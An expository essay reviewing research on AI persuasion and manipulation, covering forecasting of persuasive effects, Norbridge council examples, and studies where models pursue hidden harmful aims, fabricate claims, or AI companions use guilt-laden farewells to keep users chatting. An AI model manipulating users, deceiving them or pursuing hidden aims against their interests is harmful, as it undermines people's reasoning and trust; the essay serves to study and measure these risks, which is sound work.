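| Topic | True effects of drafts A, B and C | Predicted effects |
|---|---|---|
| Library opening hours | 9, 10, 11 | 11, 10, 9 |
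| Closing Mill Street | 5, 6, 7 | 7, 6, 5 |
| A rise in council tax | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |

The correlation across all nine drafts is 0.88, but within every topic the predictions rank the drafts in exactly the wrong order. A council that used them to choose a draft would print the worst one each time. The correlation is high only because the predictions reflect that opinions about library hours are easier to change than opinions about tax.

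The predictions don't have to be perverse for this to happen. Suppose each prediction, after rescaling, is the true effect plus a random error. If the true effects have a standard deviation of τ and the errors a standard deviation of e, the correlation is

r = τ ÷ √(τ² + e²)

When τ is 5 points and e is 3.6, the correlation is 0.81 and the model picks the better of two texts about 80 per cent of the time. That percentage comes from the formula used for the perfect judge with noisy results, with e in place of s. Drafts on a single topic may differ by only a point or so. If τ falls to 1 and the errors stay the same size, the correlation drops to 0.27 and the model picks the better draft 59 per cent of the time.

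Real models may do better than this, because some of their error is the same for all drafts on a topic. A model that overrates every leaflet about Mill Street by 3 points still ranks them correctly. But correlations were lower in the megastudies, as we would expect if similar interventions are harder to tell apart. GPT-6 Astra's median error of 0.053 standard deviations would be 1.3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25, about as large as the differences the council cares about.

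In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested models on texts that share a topic. They used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. A poster who changes their mind marks the reply responsible with a delta symbol. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each pair from the same post, in which one reply had earned a delta and the other had not. They gave every reply separately to eight models, prompting each model to answer as the poster whether the reply had changed their view.

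Agreement with the real posters, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Since half the replies had earned a delta, guessing would be right half the time. GPT-5.5 was right about 59 per cent of the time and GPT-4o-mini about 54 per cent.

The models also weighed some features differently than people did. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both posters and models, but replies that brought in new material persuaded posters more often, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. The models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with people, so averaging several models' judgments would not remove the errors they share.

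These discouraging results understate how well the models can rank replies. Each model judged the replies one at a time, so its score depended on how readily it accepted them as persuasive. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted a reply in 37.6 per cent of its judgements, while GLM-4.7's most common error was rejecting replies that had worked. All eight models also accepted fewer replies when told to judge as outside observers. A fairer test of ranking would have the models choose the more persuasive reply in each pair. The deltas are also an imperfect standard, because each records one person's public reaction. The poster may have been persuaded by a reply without awarding a delta, or may never have read the reply. Even a judge who knew every reply's average effect on readers would often disagree with the deltas.

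Individual changes of mind in a conversation are hard to predict for the same reason. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026), 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a related statement on a scale of 0 to 100.

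When Shen and colleagues asked language models to predict these changes, the predictions correlated with the actual changes at about 0.3 to 0.5. Some models consistently overestimated the changes and others consistently underestimated them. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation between people. These correlations aren't comparable with the 0.85 for survey experiments, where averaging over hundreds of participants removes most individual variation. A model that predicts individuals this badly could still predict the average change well if its errors cancelled out.

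### Combining forecasts with a small test

A forecast that is too high by an unknown amount becomes much more useful once the council has measured a few real effects. Suppose it has 1,000 drafts and wants to know how persuasive they are on average. A model predicts an effect for every draft, and the average prediction is 8 points. The council picks 50 drafts at random and tests each on real residents against a control group. The measured effects come out 3 points below the predictions on average. The combined estimate is

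average prediction for all texts + average of (measured − predicted) for the tested texts

which is 8 − 3, or 5 points.

This works because the true average effect for all 1,000 drafts equals their average prediction plus their average error (true effect minus prediction). The council already knows the average prediction, and the 50 random drafts provide an estimate of the average error that is correct on average. This holds even if the model predicts no better than chance. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

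It depends on several assumptions. The council must choose the 50 drafts at random from the 1,000. The measured effects must be unbiased, which requires randomly assigning readers and handling dropouts fairly. The residents in the test must resemble the people who will get the leaflet, and the control condition must be the one the council cares about. The model must predict the effects without using the results for the 50 drafts, since a model trained on them would appear more accurate on those drafts than on the other 950.

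The council could easily break the first of these by testing only the most promising drafts. Suppose the predictions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points, and each extra point of prediction goes with only 0.3 points of real effect. The 50 drafts with the highest predictions will then have an average prediction of about 20.4 and an average effect of about 8.7. The formula would subtract the difference, 11.7, from 8 to give −3.7, and the council would wrongly conclude that its average leaflet puts people off.

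Even with random selection, adding the model's predictions can make the estimate less precise. Suppose the measured effects have a standard deviation of 3 points and a correlation of 0.6 with the predictions. The average of the 50 measured effects alone has a standard error of 3 ÷ √50, or 0.42 points. The combined estimate has a standard error of 0.68 points, because the predictions vary so widely that subtracting them adds more noise than it removes.

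The remedy is to give the predictions less weight:

average measured effect + w × (average prediction for all texts − average prediction for the tested texts)

This formula matches the first one when w = 1 and doesn't use the model's predictions when w = 0. The best weight is the correlation times the standard deviation of the measured effects, divided by the standard deviation of the predictions. Here that is 0.6 × 3 ÷ 6, or 0.3. If the 50 tested drafts had an average prediction of 8.4 and an average measured effect of 5.4, the first formula would give 5.0 and the weighted formula 5.3. The standard error falls to 0.34.

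At the best weight, using the model multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between predicted and measured effects. With a correlation of 0.6, 50 tested drafts are as informative as 78 would be without the model. With a correlation of 0.27, as for the similar drafts above, they are only as informative as 54. Testing each draft on few readers adds noise to the measured effects, which lowers the correlation and limits how much the model can help.

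Studies of this method have found similarly modest gains. Hou and Wang describe a comparison in one survey of diet, where adding predictions with a well-chosen weight improved the estimates about as much as adding 14 per cent more participants would have, but giving the predictions full weight made the estimates worse. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) found generally smaller gains for attitudes than for health, because attitudes are harder to predict from demographic details. In Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated groups discussing foreign policy moved in the same direction as human groups in five of six comparisons. Adding the simulated answers to a small human sample only sometimes improved the estimate.

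The same approach can reduce the number of readers needed instead of the number of drafts tested. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) considers experiments in which a model predicts every participant's answer but researchers observe only some of the real answers. It derives estimates of the average effect that stay unbiased however poor the predictions are. Norbridge could therefore test one leaflet on fewer residents and use predictions for the rest.

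Both versions estimate an average, so the council can't use either to find the best of its 1,000 drafts. To look for a strong draft, it could test the 20 with the highest predictions, then test the winner again on new readers. This is a sensible use of a model that ranks only moderately well, because the best of the 20 will probably beat a randomly chosen draft even if the best of the 1,000 isn't among them. The council would still need a separate random sample to estimate the average.

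## Which features of a text cause the effect

Norbridge council can learn from a trial of twenty drafts which leaflet to print, but not why that leaflet worked. If it knew why, it could write better drafts instead of choosing among the ones it has. Even with a perfect experiment, the council could get the reason wrong if it took the natural approach of comparing the drafts' features with their effects.

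### Four drafts and three explanations

Suppose the council randomly assigns four drafts to so many residents that chance no longer matters. It also counts confident phrases, such as "there is no doubt that":

| Draft | Checkable claims | Words | Confident phrases | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 60 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 100 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 140 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 180 | 4 | 5 |

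In the council's test, drafts with more claims worked better, by half a point per claim, but they were also longer and more confident. Three formulas fit the results perfectly: 1 + 0.5 × claims, 0.5 + 0.025 × words, and 1 + confident phrases. More readers wouldn't help the council choose between the formulas, because it never varied the number of claims separately from the length or the tone.

The truth could also be a mixture. In these drafts, each extra claim comes with 20 extra words and half a confident phrase, so

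apparent effect per claim = true effect per claim + 20 × effect per word + 0.5 × effect per confident phrase

If a claim is really worth 0.2 points, a word 0.005 and a confident phrase 0.4, the total is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2, which is the same 0.5. The council would then estimate the value of a claim at two and a half times its true value.

Two more drafts would help show which feature causes the effect. Both would have 100 words and two confident phrases, but one would make two claims and the other eight. If only claims matter, the drafts' effects would be 2 and 5 points. If only length or only tone matters, both effects would be 3 points. With the mixture, the effects would differ by 1.2 points.

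Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of claims, because the draft with two claims has to fill the rest of its 100 words with something else, such as an anecdote. A persuasive anecdote would make the extra claims in the other draft look useless. The measured effect of a feature depends on what replaces it, just as the measured effect of a text depends on the control condition.

### Isolating one feature

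Researchers often have hundreds of texts and no fixed list of features to test. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* warns against discovering features and estimating their effects on the same data. If a computer tests 100 features that have no effect, about five will pass the conventional 5 per cent significance threshold by chance. The same problem is harder to notice when a researcher decides what counts as "confident" after seeing which texts did well.

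The paper's remedy is to split the data at random. The researcher explores one half freely, writes down a fixed rule for measuring each promising feature, and applies the rule to the other half. Halving the data makes the estimates less precise, with a standard error about 1.4 times as large. The split also protects only against patterns that arise by chance. In the Norbridge example, larger effects would be associated with claims, length and confidence alike in both halves, so the researcher would still have to assume that nothing else important changes along with the chosen feature.

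Rewriting the texts is more direct. The researcher changes one feature of each text and randomly assigns readers to the original or the new version. Language models make the rewriting inexpensive, but they rarely change only one feature. A model that removes the costs from the Norbridge paragraph may also shorten it and soften its tone. The researcher can detect these changes by measuring length and tone in both versions. It also helps to have the model rewrite the paragraph twice, once keeping the costs and once removing them, so that any side effects of rewriting appear in both versions.

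*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (February 2026) varies a quality of a text by changing a language model's internal activity as it writes. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many components, some of which correspond to recognisable qualities of the text. Strengthening or weakening one component produces texts with more or less of that quality. The researcher then has to adjust for everything else in the texts. A full numerical summary of a text also captures the quality under study, so adjusting for the whole summary would leave nothing to compare. The paper therefore removes the part of the summary that tracks the quality before adjusting.

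Most experiments on persuasion by language models randomise the instructions that the model receives. They reliably show the effect of the instructions, but not which of the resulting changes in the text caused it.

### Models, training and conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues randomised instructions, models and training methods in their study of 19 models and 707 political issues. The three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025. In total, 42,357 people took part, or 76,977 if people are counted once for each experiment they joined. Participants rated their agreement with statements on one issue before and after talking to a model for two to ten turns. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. Most of the control group talked to a model about something harmless, such as dogs or e-books.

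Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by a model. A message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved them by 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 points and a further 3.60. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the conversations as more persuasive than the messages by 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5, although 2.94 is 48 per cent of 6.1.

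A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. The effect of the message faded less, according to the paper's supplement. In the first set of conversations, the effect of talking to GPT-4o fell from 8.8 points to 3.2, while the effect of reading its message fell from 6.1 to 3.0. The advantage of conversation had almost disappeared, though the later estimates are imprecise and the real gap could be a point or more.

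Larger models were more persuasive. The effect rose by 1.59 points (interval 1.07 to 2.13) for each tenfold increase in the computation used in initial training. Post-training could matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two are probably the same size. Giving the model information about the participant, such as their existing opinion, added only 0.43 points on average.

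Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a conversation would change the participant's mind. They then used this reward model to pick the reply with the highest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates at each turn. With two versions of Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download and modify, this added 2.32 points to a baseline effect of 7.3. The smaller version became about as persuasive as GPT-4o from August 2024. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike. Training Llama to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no clear effect (0.26 points).

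### Eight prompts

In every persuasive conversation, the model also received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, and the other six suggested different strategies. Across all three experiments, the information prompt had the largest average effect, 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt.

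The table shows the results of the third experiment, which tested only commercial models:

| Prompt | Claims per conversation | Effect relative to basic prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | +2.81 |
| Debating techniques | 12.8 | +1.16 |
| Free choice of all strategies | 12.4 | +1.87 |
| Norms (other people agree) | 12.0 | −0.91 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | −0.80 |
| Basic | 4.3 | 0 |
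| Deep canvassing (listen first) | 2.4 | −3.47 |
| Appeals to the participant's moral values | 2.1 | −1.82 |

Because the prompts were assigned at random, the last column is a fair estimate of each prompt's effect with these models. The relationship between the two columns is less certain. Across the eight prompts, the number of claims and the persuasive effect correlated at 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. An earlier draft by Hackenburg and colleagues gave 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. The true correlation could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to almost perfect. The interval is wide, even in so large a study, because the correlation compares only eight prompts. Adding participants would make the estimate for each prompt more precise, but it would not add more prompts to compare.

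Hackenburg and colleagues also estimate that each additional claim is associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). This rate fits some of their results badly. In the table, the information prompt produced 17.5 more claims than the basic prompt, which would add 5.2 points at this rate, but the actual gain was only 2.81. The norms prompt produced 7.6 more claims but was almost a point less persuasive. The reward model added just 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models, which would account for about 0.35 points, so about 2 points of its gain probably came from something else.

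Another analysis covers every combination of model, prompt, training and personal information in the experiments. It predicts the number of claims in each condition, then tests how well that number explains the differences in persuasion. The number of claims accounts for 44 per cent of the variation between conditions, and for 75 per cent when the analysis includes only models that their developers had post-trained. These are shares of the variation that the conditions can explain, not of all the variation between people. The analysis has the same weakness as the four Norbridge drafts. If a condition makes a model's replies longer and more confident as well as more factual, the analysis attributes the effect of all three to the number of claims.

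Participants also rated how much they felt they had learned, and across the eight prompts these ratings correlated with persuasion at 0.90 (0.55 to 1.00). This supports the importance of information and makes it unlikely that the main finding is a quirk of how GPT-4o counts claims. However, changing their minds may itself lead people to say they learned a lot.

There is strong evidence that asking these models for facts made them more persuasive, but only suggestive evidence that the number of facts was responsible.

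### More persuasive and less accurate

The information prompt also made the models less accurate. In this table, also from the third experiment, the first figure in each cell is the average for the other seven prompts and the second is for the information prompt:

| Model | Claims per conversation | Share accurate | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
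| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

Other gains in persuasion also came with losses in accuracy. The reward model reduced the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations whose settings it predicted would be most persuasive. Those conversations had an average effect of 15.9 points and 30 per cent of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 9.4 points and 16 per cent overall.

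More persuasive models were not always less accurate. Among the open models that Hackenburg and colleagues post-trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The reward model had no clear effect on the accuracy of the commercial models.

There are two obvious explanations for the usual pattern. One is that false claims persuade, since a model can invent impressive statistics. The other is that inaccuracy is a by-product of pushing a model to make more claims. Making more claims persuades more people, and it separately lowers accuracy because the model runs out of facts it can state reliably and starts using ones it states less reliably.

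To help decide between these, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model given the ordinary information prompt. If false claims were the source of the persuasion, the fabrication prompt should have made the model more persuasive. Its share of accurate claims fell by 2.51 points, but its persuasive effect did not rise; the estimate was 0.73 points lower, with an interval from −1.74 to 0.28.

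This makes it unlikely that the instruction to fabricate helped much. But the test was mild because the instruction changed accuracy so little, whereas the information prompt alone reduced the newer GPT-4o's accuracy by 16 points. An experiment that made most of a model's claims false could have a different result.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. They found no significant positive relationship in any of the experiments. In the third, each accurate claim was associated with about 0.31 more points of persuasion, and each inaccurate claim with almost none. Some of these associations are hard to interpret as effects of the claims themselves. In the first set of conversations, the same method associates each inaccurate claim with over two fewer points of persuasion, probably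 because the weakest models in that set made more errors and were also worse at arguing.

The table gives another reason to doubt that false claims caused the gain. Multiplying the number of claims by the share that were accurate suggests that the newer GPT-4o made about 17 accurate claims per conversation under the information prompt, compared with 7 under the other prompts. Participants in the information condition received many more true claims as well as more false ones, so the true ones could explain the gain. The by-product explanation is somewhat better supported than the alternative.

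### The same prompt with newer models

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same information prompt to newer models and got a different result. They ran one experiment in August 2025 with 12,988 participants and another in November with 6,157. The conversations were about two American policies: raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Participants watched an unrelated video or talked to one of four models, which had either the information prompt or a plain instruction to persuade. In November, the model always argued against the participant's existing view.

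In August, conversations with the models raised the share of people who supported the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted 43 seconds and a conversation could last more than eight minutes, so the difference may be partly due to format.

But the information prompt had no consistent advantage in the share of participants who supported the chatbot's side at all. On the minimum wage, it beat the plain prompt by 0.6 points in August and 0.3 in November. On tuition, it did worse by 1.4 and 2.6 points. On the full five-point scale, which is closer to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured, the information prompt was slightly ahead in all four comparisons, by an average of 0.036 scale points, or about 0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues found an advantage of 2.29 points, so the two studies disagree less than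 their headline conclusions suggest.

The averages also hide large differences between models. These are the effects on the five-point scale:

| Model | Experiment | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | August | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Grok 4 | August | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November | 0.50 | 0.65 |
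| Gemini 3 | November | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 | November | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Grok 4 | November | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The information prompt did better in six of the eight comparisons, and both exceptions involve GPT models. The individual November figures are quite uncertain, with standard errors of about 0.08 to 0.18, but the drop for GPT models appears in both experiments. The drop is surprising because in Hackenburg and colleagues' third experiment, GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o gained more from the same prompt than the other models did.

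The November conversations suggest a reason. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 of them from 1 to 5 on ten persuasive strategies. Under the information prompt, GPT-5's average rating for citing sources, evidence and numbers rose from 1.8 to 4.8, but its ratings fell from 4.0 to 2.8 for asking about the participant's situation and from 3.3 to 2.7 for building rapport. It also hedged more and suggested actions such as signing a petition less often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also cited much more evidence, but its ratings for questions and rapport changed far less. For GPT-5, the prompt replaced other strategies with facts, and those other strategies may have caused most of the persuasion.

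Chen and colleagues also tested which strategies were associated with larger changes in opinion. Each extra rating point for evidence and numbers was associated with a change of 0.007 scale points (−0.013 to 0.026), which stayed close to zero when they adjusted for the model or the prompt. Calls to action had the strongest positive association (0.379), and arguing with the participant had the strongest negative one (−0.334).

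The result for evidence adds little to the comparison of prompts, though it appears to directly contradict Hackenburg and colleagues. The average evidence rating was about 1.9 under the plain prompt and 4.6 under the information prompt, so much of the variation in ratings came from the prompts. Because the two prompts were about equally persuasive overall, the association between evidence ratings and persuasion was bound to be small.

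Adjusting for the prompt removes this problem, but the participant still influences what the model writes. A model may cite more evidence to someone who resists, which would make evidence look less persuasive than it is. It may also suggest calling a politician only to someone who already agrees, which would make calls to action look more persuasive than they are. Chen and colleagues give a similar warning and call the analysis exploratory. They also didn't split their data. A model proposed the ten strategies from sample conversations and their persuasion results, and the later test appears to have included those conversations. The samples were probably a small part of the total, so the overlap matters less than the participants' influence.

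Two other differences could help to reconcile the studies. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims, whereas Chen and colleagues rated how prominent sources and numbers were, so a conversation with twenty factual claims but no named sources or figures would have a high count and a low rating. The studies also covered different issues. Many participants will have already heard the main facts about the minimum wage, while the set of 707 issues includes many that people have rarely considered. If persuasion depends on new information, the information prompt should help more with the less familiar issues. Neither study tests this directly.

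Chen and colleagues think the choice of models is one likely explanation. They also question an experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which models persuaded less when they were not allowed to use facts. Such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general, so the drop in persuasion can't all be attributed to the missing facts. GPT-5 had the opposite problem, because asking it for facts seems to have removed other things.

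A better test would start with GPT-5's replies under the plain prompt. For half of the participants, a second model could add evidence to each reply before they saw it, while keeping the questions, rapport and suggested actions. The other half would get replies with the same amount of added text but no new facts.

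## Manipulative wording and successful manipulation

Developers look for ordinary parts of an argument, such as facts, questions and calls to action, and also for tactics that few people would defend, like false promises and invented deadlines. The evidence that a model using more of these tactics is better at manipulating people is surprisingly weak.

### Process and outcome

Suppose the Norbridge leaflet ended with "If you oppose the closure, the next accident will be on your conscience." The council would be using guilt in place of a reason, even if every resident found the sentence ridiculous.

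Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation by its process. It bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts, whereas rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person can weigh. They call the wrong in using such a process "process harm", and it occurs whether or not the attempt works. "Outcome harm" occurs only if the attempt changes the person's beliefs or behaviour in a way that goes against their interests.

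A text can do one kind of harm without the other. The sentence about accidents could do process harm without changing anyone's mind. An accurate leaflet that uses no manipulative tactics could persuade a shopkeeper to support a closure that ruins the shop. An exaggerated warning might help someone by getting them to stop smoking.

Researchers measure process harm and outcome harm indirectly. For process harm, Akbulut and colleagues used propensity, the share of replies with at least one manipulative tactic. For outcome harm, they used efficacy, how often people changed their beliefs or acted after talking to the model. Someone who comes to support high-speed rail after talking to a chatbot hasn't obviously been harmed and may just have heard a good argument, so the researchers call the second measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy".

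### Nine studies of one model

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, one for each combination of three countries (Britain, the United States and India) and three subjects (public policy, finance and health). In each study, about a third of the participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, explicitly instructed to use manipulative tactics in pursuit of a hidden aim, such as winning support for a policy. Another third talked to the same model when it had the hidden aim but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive or invent misinformation. The rest read static cards that also favoured one side.

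In the policy studies, participants considered proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they compared two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. Everyone gave an answer from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation or the cards.

The researchers turned these answers into two yes-or-no outcomes. People who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards counted as having "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. People who started neutral or on the same side counted as having "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. These cut-offs discard a lot of information. A move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, while a move from 10 to 49 counts as no change.

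Participants then had two chances to act on their final view. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the others, they could ask to see an adviser and, depending on the study, stake bonus money on their investments or give some up for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants didn't learn this until the end.

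Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In public policy, 232 people flipped after talking to the model with only a hidden aim, and 276 did not. After the cards, 174 flipped and 379 did not. This gives

odds ratio = (232 ÷ 276) ÷ (174 ÷ 379) = 1.83

with a 95 per cent interval from 1.43 to 2.35. A value of 1 would mean that the model and the cards did equally well. The figure is easy to misread as 83 per cent more flips. In fact, 46 per cent of people flipped after talking to the model and 31 per cent after the cards, which is about 45 per cent more.

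An odds ratio also depends on how persuasive the cards were. When instructed to manipulate, the model strengthened the beliefs of 49 per cent of people in finance and 59 per cent in health. The cards did so for 17 per cent in finance and 58 per cent in health. The odds ratio for strengthened belief was therefore much higher in finance (4.76) than in health (1.04), even though the model strengthened the beliefs of a larger share of people in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have been more appealing because they took the form of reviews by other users.

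### More tactics, similar results

In public policy, the model judge had found tactics in 30.3 per cent of replies with instructions to manipulate and 8.8 per cent with only the hidden aim. The effects on participants were much closer together:

| Public policy | Cards | Hidden aim only | Instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened their belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Flipped their belief | 31% | 46% | 49% |
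| Agreed to sign the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |

No difference between the last two columns is statistically significant. For flipped beliefs, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 3 points in favour of the hidden aim alone to about 9 points in favour of the instructions. This rules out a very large benefit from using over three times as many tactics, but not a modest one.

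Results in the other subjects were more mixed. The instructions to manipulate raised the share of people who strengthened their belief, from 42 to 49 per cent in finance and from 50 to 59 per cent in health. In health, they also raised the share who flipped, from 41 to 55 per cent. These three differences are statistically significant, and the other five in finance and health are not.

In all twelve comparisons across the three subjects, the group whose model was told to manipulate came out ahead, although in one case by less than a tenth of a point. The comparisons aren't independent, because the same people supplied several of the outcomes, but the pattern suggests that the instructions gave the model a small advantage that most of the individual tests could not detect. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity is "not consistently predictive" of efficacy, which is more accurate than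 calling the two unrelated.

It is also unclear whether the tactics produced the advantage. The researchers counted tactics only in public policy, where the differences in outcomes were small, so we don't know how many the model used in the health conversations. Participants in the health studies also rated the model as more knowledgeable (3.32 out of 5, against 2.78) and more helpful (3.16 against 2.71) when it was told to manipulate, so the advantage may have come from its being a better conversation partner. And because only the other prompt forbade deception, the model may have made different claims to the two groups as well as using different tactics.

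An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical problems with one of three AI agents. In emotional problems, such as a conflict with another person, 12.8 per cent of decisions shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with a neutral agent. This rose to 42.3 per cent with an agent that had a hidden harmful aim, and was 41.5 per cent with one that also had a list of psychological tactics. The hidden aim clearly mattered much more than the list. However, each group had only about 40 people for each type of problem, so adding the list could still have raised or lowered the rate by ten points. The agent without the list may also have used similar tactics on its own.

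Efficacy also varied by country. In health and public policy, Indian participants were less likely than British or American ones to strengthen their beliefs, but more likely to act on them. Counting tactics in the model's replies would not have shown this difference, nor would asking participants only about their beliefs.

### Which tactics went with belief change

Counting all manipulative tactics together gives them equal weight, but their effects may differ. Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning other groups and sowing doubt were associated with more. If these associations are causal, a model that appealed to guilt more often could become more manipulative in its wording but less effective at changing beliefs.

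They are too weak a basis for that conclusion. The analysis was exploratory and did not correct for multiple tests, although eight tactics and four outcomes make 32 possible pairs. More importantly, the researchers randomised the instructions rather than the individual tactics. A model may use guilt when someone keeps disagreeing, which would make guilt look ineffective.

Researchers have to assign manipulative tactics at random to find out what each one does. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) did this in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones. All five kept people talking longer, but some worked much better than others. People sent an average of 0.23 more messages after the neutral farewell, 0.93 after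 a plea that began "I exist solely for you", and 3.60 after the companion said it had one more thing to tell them.

Counting tactics would give these replies equal weight, although the hint of something more added almost five times as many messages as the plea. The most common tactics are also not necessarily the strongest. De Freitas and colleagues said goodbye 1,200 times to companions on six popular apps. Among the manipulative replies, 34 per cent suggested the user was leaving too soon, a tactic that added only 0.75 messages in the experiment. Another 16 per cent hinted that the user would miss out on something.

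This experiment used one sentence for each tactic, so a differently worded appeal to guilt might work better or worse. It also measured behaviour, not belief. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative farewell, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, so the tactics had delayed them without changing their minds.

Shen and colleagues compared manipulation scores with changes in belief. They had GPT-4o score all 1,035 of their conversations about everyday advice, using prompts from several existing methods for detecting manipulation, deception and unethical persuasion. Of the nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness had a statistically significant correlation with how far people's beliefs moved, at just 0.137. The other eight correlations ranged from −0.049 to 0.039.

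Differences between individuals would weaken any such correlation, but they are probably not the whole explanation. The models also forecast the changes from the same conversations and each person's initial rating, and those forecasts correlated with the actual changes at about 0.4. The conversations therefore contained some information about how far people would move, and the manipulation scores captured little of it.

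### When readers can see the tactics

The effect of a tactic may also depend on whether the reader recognises it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask an AI agent for advice on a topic such as managing money. The agent had a hidden harmful aim, such as steering them towards risky investments. After the agent's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice warning that the agent could be manipulative. From then on, their interface tagged replies that used a manipulative tactic. They could click a reply to see the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it.

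People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the agent's aim on a scale from 0 to 100 without the disclosures, and 3.3 points with them. Allowing for differences between topics, the disclosures reduced the shift by 12.1 points (interval 7.9 to 16.3). This reduction is far larger than the point or two by which an AI label changed the effect of policy messages.

The agent had the same instructions in both groups, so anyone who knew only the model and its prompt would have predicted the same effect for both. In the notation B(i, t, s), the disclosures changed s, because readers no longer took the advice to come from a disinterested assistant. They probably changed the text t as well, because the agent had instructions to back off when someone resisted. The experiment shows that what readers know can greatly change the outcome of a conversation, but it does not show that identical words had different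 effects.

Most readers didn't use this knowledge to confront the agent. They showed no resistance in 40.5 per cent of their messages, and questioned its motives or told it to stop manipulating them in fewer than 5 per cent. Their trust in its good intentions fell by 0.84 standard deviations, but their intention to follow at least some of its advice fell by only 0.52. Their confidence in their own beliefs rose by about 11 points whether or not they saw the disclosures.

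Smith and colleagues disclosed the tactics and the hidden incentive together, so it is hard to say which part of the intervention worked. Learning about the incentive might have been enough. Participants had also just read that the agent was manipulating them, so some may have kept their ratings steady to avoid looking gullible.

The experiment also had no honest agent with similar warnings, so we can't tell whether the disclosures helped people recognise bad advice or just made them distrust all advice. General distrust is a concern because, in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, a warning about political bias made ChatGPT less successful at correcting economic misconceptions.

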